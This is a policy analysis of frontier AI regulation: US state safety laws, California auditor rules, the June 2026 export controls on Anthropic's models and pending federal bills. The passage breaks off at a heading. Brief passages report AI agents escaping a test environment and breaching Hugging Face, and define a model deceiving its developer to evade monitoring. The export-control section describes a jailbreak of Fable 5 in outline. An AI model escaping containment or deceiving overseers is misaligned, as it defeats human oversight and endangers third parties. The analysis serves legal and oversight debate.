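The objection is stronger for AI because good practice is less settled, so a developer could fairly argue that it had no clear way to know what the duty required. After the Hugging Face breach, experts quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said it was still unclear which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

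A legislature can have the regulator give the duty more detail over time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) would base a developer's duty of care on standards and reasonable practice, informed by expert knowledge of the risks. ARI (2026) proposes minimum federal standards for the safety frameworks that developers publish. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive can approve codes of practice under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Failing to follow a code is not an offence in itself, but a court will treat the failure as proof of a breach unless the defendant shows that it met the duty in another way. Companies therefore know one way to comply but can still use a better one.

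HSE is already applying this approach to AI in workplaces. HSE Network (2026) reports that HSE considers AI to be covered by the existing Act, because the Act sets goals and does not prescribe methods. According to Burges Salmon's *Regulating AI*, HSE expects employers to assess AI risks, including cyber threats, and is supporting work on standards for AI used with machinery.

Codes take time to write, so the first developers under a new duty would have little guidance. A legislature could protect them by providing that a first breach usually leads to an order to fix the problem, with penalties only if the developer disobeys the order or had plainly recognized the danger. British inspectors already issue such orders, called improvement notices.

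A regulator could draw on companies' own rules when writing the first codes. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The regulator could ask other developers whether this rule is workable and then put it in a code. A developer could still use a different rule if it could show that its rule stopped dangerous activity at least as quickly.

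## What do the US state laws on frontier AI require?

California, New York and Illinois each require the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but let the developers decide how strict it is. None of the three laws contains a general duty to be reasonably safe, and none lets an official reject a plan for being too weak.

Most of the text is the same in all three states' laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, which California created in SB 53 and the other two followed. New York's legislature first passed a different version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act in December after negotiating changes, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March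 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the earlier text with one modelled on California's. The change removed the restriction on deployment, which was the only real safety duty that any of the three states had enacted.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further than the other states by requiring an independent audit every year.

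| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Duty to be reasonably safe | No | No | No |
| Duty to publish a plan and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official can reject a weak plan | No | No | No |
| Official can write new rules | Only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules | Yes, to implement the act and add reporting duties | No general power |
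| Official can order a dangerous model stopped | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
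| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Which developers and which risks

New York and Illinois use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a "large" developer. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

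The plans have to deal with catastrophic risk. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the other two states copied, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

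- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out information that is already publicly available in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and declines in a company's share price. It also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If 10,000 fraudsters each used a model to steal $200,000, the $2 billion in losses would fall outside the definition because they came from many incidents and people were directing the model.

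### Writing a plan and following it

The laws call the plan a frontier AI framework and list ten topics it must cover. These include how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. An attorney general could sue over a plan that omitted one of the ten topics, but the laws set no minimum standard for any of them.

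Suppose two developers each build a model that can help design a biological weapon. The first has promised in its plan not to release such a model until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. The second has promised only that a committee will consider the risk. Both release their models with the same weak safeguards and no outside tests. The first has broken its plan and faces a penalty, while the second has complied with the law. Company lawyers may well recommend vaguer promises as a result.

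New York allows slightly less vagueness than California. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A developer in any of the three states may weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and no official has to accept the justification.

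The same gap would affect a case about OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests. Under SB 53, the attorney general would first have to find a promise in OpenAI's framework to monitor such tests. Without one, OpenAI would not have violated the framework by leaving the tests unmonitored, however cheap monitoring would have been.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about how well they are following their plans, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Under this rule, the attorney general can bring a case against a developer that lies about its safeguards, but not against one that openly admits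 they are poor.

### What officials may do

New York gives the most power to its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules to implement the act and add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. For example, it could require developers to explain what they learned from an incident. It probably could not set a minimum level of safety, because the legislature removed a ban on unreasonably risky models from the act, and a court applying *Boreali* would weigh that removal against the office's authority.

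New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company's owners, offices and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, neither law lets the regulator refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

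An attorney general might try to use another law to stop a model. New York's attorney general, for example, can ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. But the violation would be failing to follow a plan or file a report, so the court would still not be deciding whether the model was safe enough.

### Incidents that developers must report

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but it covers theft of model weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If spies copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was physically hurt, the developer would not normally have to report the theft under any of the three laws.

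Developers must report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They do not have to report this behaviour if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach met this definition. The agents escaped their test environment, but a court might not find that they deceived OpenAI by doing so. OpenAI could also argue that it had designed the test to elicit hacking, and California could reply that OpenAI had not designed it to elicit an escape. If the breach qualified, California's deadline was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

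New York and Illinois have a shorter deadline and a stricter trigger. Their 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks before 20 July, so a state with this rule could argue that the company should have reported earlier. This rule is better because a developer gains nothing by being slow to connect the evidence it already has.

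### Employees who raise concerns

California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the state's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates on any investigation.

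An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. Illinois amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on other laws.

California also makes these cases easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the developer's action against her, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Protecting these reports matters to the whole scheme because outsiders can read a developer's plan but will rarely know whether its staff are following it.

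### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety and give it access to unredacted documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own plan, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

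The auditor does not have to decide whether the plan is adequate. In the earlier example, it would report the first developer for breaking its promise and could find nothing wrong with the second. A review of internal controls could still reveal dangerous gaps. An auditor at OpenAI might have noticed that the company's monitoring software did not cover its hacking tests.

The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions to protect trade secrets, security and similar interests. The act guarantees the state agency and the attorney general only a redacted copy, so they may find it hard to check the auditor's reasoning unless the attorney general obtains the full report in a lawsuit.

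### California's independent verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI evaluators. SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an organisation over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help the agency identify standards.

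AB 1405 applies to AI auditors more widely. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, the agency must create a registry, and people who offer or conduct AI audits must meet registration requirements. CIO Dive reports that the registry includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

Neither law gives California an audit requirement like the one in Illinois. The final text of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill expressly lets developers choose not to hire a verifier, and his office calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework".

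Earlier versions of SB 813 had more ambitious provisions that did not survive. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have let private bodies certify models and presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, much like the softer version of Ball's proposal. Another would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. A California Assembly analysis describes a version in which auditors could have assessed models against an "advanced safety standard".

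In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is now relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives developers some reason to volunteer for an audit, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to hire an auditor.

Verifiers' independence will be difficult to achieve even with good rules. According to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether a verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, so the agency will have to decide whether free credits create such dependence. If it prohibits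 them, someone else will have to pay for expensive investigations.

### Penalties and enforcement

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that counts as large, and much less for the leading developers. Penalties for several violations could add up, but a developer that expects to earn far more from an early release could treat them as a cost of doing business.

Frontier developers with lower revenue have some duties, such as reporting incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. This gap is significant because a company can train a dangerous model before it earns much money.

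Only California's law was in force in 2026, so New York and Illinois could not yet bring cases under theirs. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether developers are complying. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries of the reports in January 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

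### Can disclosure lead to standards?

Critics object that developers set their own standards. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", as quoted by the website anintent. The Illinois audit only partly addresses this objection, because the developer still sets the standards it is audited against.

Supporters reply that legislators need better evidence before they can write good minimum standards. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Mandatory reports would give officials and the public accurate information and help them recognise good practice. Legislators also accepted that they might need further laws if smaller companies' models became dangerous.

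This reply has some merit. If most developers publish plans that include a particular safety test, officials can ask the others why they omit it. Injured people can ask the same question in court, because the three laws preserve existing legal duties and remedies.

But the laws are not well designed to produce this evidence. Developers can redact their plans, and the incident summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. Because there are few frontier developers and the definition of an incident is narrow, a summary may contain almost nothing. Near misses would be more informative, but developers don't have to report most of them.

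California's officials could recommend that the legislature require a certain safeguard, but they could not require it themselves, even if they learned that every careful developer used it. The legislature could have let them set minimum standards once the evidence supported them, which would have kept the advantages of disclosure and given disclosure a clearer purpose.

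## Can a government stop a frontier model without a law written for it?

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market worldwide for at least about two weeks, although Congress had never given anyone the power to suspend a model. The government used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. No court ruled on whether this was legal. The legal argument was plausible for part of what the government did and weak for the rest.

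### A quarrel with the Pentagon

The models belonged to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which was already in court against the government. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

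Anthropic refused. Within days, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled these measures illegal in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, given it no prior hearing and violated the statute on supply chain risks. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was meant to support. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

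### A voluntary testing scheme

Officials were considering a review of new models with strong hacking abilities. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the President had no clear power to require such a review. They found the Defense Production Act a poor fit because Congress wrote it mainly to secure goods that the military needs. They proposed voluntary tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

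On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The National Security Agency would administer classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

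### From the letter to the release

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. The requirement would last until further notice, Bloomberg (2026) reported, and the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'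 nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the less protected model came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the models, because they could vet a hundred organisations but not the whole public.

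The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

### Two accounts of the danger

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's complaint about Anthropic's response.

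Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Before the release, the company, outside firms and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

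Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

This comparison is good evidence that the reported jailbreak added little danger, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. It does not show whether someone could have extended the technique to more harmful tasks. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so officials who learned that the safeguards had failed once had some reason to worry that other requests might get through. But they published no evidence that any had, and their wish for time to strengthen government systems would have applied equally to any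 rival model with the same abilities.

The two sides also disagree about how they dealt with each other. Anthropic did not respond in either statement to the claim that it had refused to pause the release, but it did say that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done this analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

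Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view, the case for withdrawing the model was weak.

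### The provisions Commerce cited

Bloomberg published Commerce's letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited in it.

One was 15 CFR 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including those from countries outside that set, such as Canada. Commerce could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer might open an account through Canada, and Lutnick did mention "diversion risks" in his second letter. That argument would support checks on customers more easily than a ban on all of them. Commerce also never explained which military-intelligence uses the models served.

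The other was 50 USC 4817(b)(1), which allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had first followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the section requires. Kessler later said that BIS consults other departments before granting a licence but does not necessarily do so before sending an is-informed letter. His answer explains the lack of interagency review but does not address public notice.

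Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, but the Anthropic order was unprecedented in its breadth.

### Is using a model an export?

Even if both provisions applied, Commerce could restrict only exports and similar transfers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it.

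A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit export law best. Sending them abroad would be an export. Giving them to a foreign engineer in California could be one too, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees may have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

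A model's answers could also count as controlled technology. The regulations cover "information necessary" to develop or use certain controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a customer in another country, its answer might qualify. But Commerce restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. This theory could support an order to block certain answers. To justify cutting off customers with harmless requests, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those requests from dangerous ones, which was the fact in dispute.

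Access is the hardest part to fit into existing law. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets a reply without seeing the weights or source code. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to cover foreign use of American technology over the internet. The bill has not become law, but its passage in the House suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such use.

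Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on millions of Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, access to a model should not count as a controlled release just because someone could distill the model. The comparison is fair, but a judge might worry more about a rival copying a frontier model than about someone copying ordinary software.

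Anthropic would also have had a problem in court. The regulations exempt software that a company has already distributed widely, and the essay suggests the exemption might cover Fable 5. But it is hard to say that Anthropic has distributed the model if customers never receive it.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" and the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain", but they disagree less than these phrases suggest. Rozenshtein wrote the day before the letter became public, and he also doubted that remote use is an export. The essay is more convincing about the order Lutnick issued, but a narrower order, limited to weights or to specified kinds of answers, might well have been lawful.

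But a court might never have examined the evidence of danger. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic could not have argued that the decision was arbitrary and capricious, one of the grounds on which it won the supply chain case. It would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### Sanctions and the control list

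The government could have tried sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind Trump's tariffs. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies providing certain cloud services to Russia, so remote access would be less of an obstacle. But the Act protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The closest existing emergency declaration concerns foreign technology entering the United States, and the Treasury has no equivalent of an is-informed letter. According to the Harvard essay, this route has an even weaker legal basis. That seems right for a worldwide ban, although sanctions against a particular foreign laboratory would be much easier to defend.

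Commerce could also have put frontier models on its public list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have created a category for model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation".

### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

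Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of disruption. The supply chain case took six months to reach judgment, whereas the export controls lasted 18 days. The government can therefore use a doubtful power repeatedly without losing in court, as long as it settles each dispute quickly.

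### Licensing in disguise

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in July. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework for testing new models and declined to publish it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though the June order rules licensing out. It also warns that the lack of public rules allows favouritism. The White House could, for example, secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee.

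The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". It opposes a formal approval process like the one for drugs, but considers the current arrangement worse. A drug regulator has to tie its decisions to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals, while nobody outside the government knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or what made it safe again.

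Kessler provided the best evidence for the charge that the scheme is hardly voluntary. Asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the June order. That is a threat to restrict the products of companies that stay out.

The charge that this amounts to licensing has limits, since a licensed developer must wait for permission and Anthropic released its models without asking for it. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree to a limited launch, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. But for a company planning its business, being stopped three days after a launch is probably little different from needing permission.

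No second export order against a model appears to have become public by late November 2026, though there may have been others, since is-informed letters are confidential. Commerce did claim more authority over remote use on 15 November, when BIS announced a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing power was not subject to the regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed the extra authority.

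The rule does not settle the question about models. Commerce can attach conditions to chips because they physically cross borders, but a model that answers from an American server stays where it is. However, BIS published the rule, which applies to every company in the same position and invites comments for 60 days. In June, Anthropic got no published, generally applicable rule and no comment period.

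### What a borrowed power lacks

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Some pending bills would create such emergency powers. Lutnick had to use a power Congress designed for another purpose, and several ordinary protections were missing.

Nobody had published criteria for withdrawing a model. The four members of Congress asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A regulator could use a similar scale but should not let the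 companies choose the score at which it must act.

Without written findings, Anthropic could not know exactly what it had to fix, and outsiders could not tell whether officials had considered Anthropic's comparison with other models. Officials say they raised the problem before sending the letter, but Anthropic had no right to see the evidence or to answer it before someone independent. A regulator facing an urgent danger may need to act first, but it could then hold a hearing within a few days. Whether the Constitution requires a hearing is a separate question.

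The order also had no end date, so Anthropic had to negotiate to get it lifted. When the controls ended, the company announced that it would give the government expanded early access to new models, share information about jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research and work towards a common industry standard. Some of these commitments built on earlier cooperation, and all of them may be sensible, but Congress had not required any of them, and Anthropic negotiated while its best product was off the market.

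Export law also sorts people by nationality rather than by how dangerous they are, a problem that better procedure would not have fixed. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital could not. The order became a general suspension only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality. A developer that checked every customer's passport could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans, because Commerce would have no export to stop.

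## What powers would pending US bills give a regulator?

Two bills before the House of Representatives would specifically authorize a federal official to stop a frontier model. Members introduced both on 23 July 2026, and Congress had passed neither by late November. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would also create a regulator with power to make some rules, while the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is mainly about shutting systems down. The campaign group ARI has published a third proposal, which puts more emphasis than either bill on bringing an order before a judge quickly.

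### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The text of U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, register with the government and hire an auditor every year.
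- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed outside body must also judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

The state laws use only a revenue threshold, $500 million a year, so they miss a company that spends heavily before it sells much. The FRONTIER Act would catch most such companies, but one that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still be in the bottom tier and would not need a safety framework.

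The regulator could raise these thresholds, so that they cover fewer models, but could not lower them. This is a strange choice, because the computing threshold will probably need to fall as algorithms improve, and the bill itself directs the regulator to take algorithmic efficiency into account.

### A "narrow" rulemaking power

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and then review them every year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". The bill doesn't use that word, so the authority's breadth depends on what "minimum requirements" means.

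Suppose the Under Secretary set a minimum requirement that no framework may allow the release of a model that can help design a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. A developer would object that the bill requires "information relating to how" it does nine things, such as setting risk thresholds and protecting model weights, so the Under Secretary can demand a fuller description of its practices but can't require safer ones. The Under Secretary would reply that a minimum is pointless if a developer can satisfy it by describing a bad practice in detail. Judges now decide such questions without deferring to the agency, and the sponsors' own word would help the developer.

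The bill also has a drafting gap. The summary says that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but section 4, which creates the duty to have a framework and the penalty for breaching that duty, does not mention those requirements. A court might infer the link, but adding a sentence to section 4 would remove the doubt. A second sentence could settle whether the requirements may cover substance.

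### What follows a bad audit

The yearly audit for large developers resembles the one in Illinois, since the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The assessment for very large developers goes further, because an independent verification organisation would report at least every six months on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. A developer whose framework promises only that a committee will consider the risk could no longer expect a favourable report.

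The bill treats mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak test for a very useful product. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $40 billion would pass, even if a $1 billion safeguard would cut those losses in half. Under Learned Hand's formula, omitting that safeguard would be negligent, because it costs far less than the $20 billion in expected losses it would prevent. Congress would do better to compare the cost of each further precaution with the harm it would prevent.

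After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the regulator receives both documents. But the bill never clearly requires the developer to carry out the recommendations. It lets the Under Secretary write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but this clause is among the rules for licensing verifiers and probably refers to verifiers' failings. The bill also protects a verifier's licence if a developer ignored its good advice, so the drafters evidently expected that some would. Short of an emergency order, the regulator can respond to a bad report by demanding another assessment, but it has no obvious way to make the developer fix the problem.

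The rules on incident reports are better. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not generally require. The public could also use the confidential reporting channel. But the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their June draft, so an employee could be fired for using the channel.

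### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The Commerce Secretary, rather than the Under Secretary, could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm covered is much the same as in the state laws. The power would apply to development and internal use as well as sales. An order could also be partial, such as disabling one feature or cutting off certain users until a safeguard is working.

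The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing within the first 10. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but would also decide the outcome. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could face up to ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million a day.

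A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order as arbitrary or capricious, but until that order was issued, no court could review the provisional one except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 44 days and let the order lapse without a court ever reviewing whether the evidence supported it. For comparison, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days.

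The bill would still improve considerably on what happened in June. An order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would help. Congress would get a copy within three days, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have covered Commerce's June letter, since the provisions cited in the letter concerned military intelligence and emerging technology. A developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the restriction.

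### Trahan's revision

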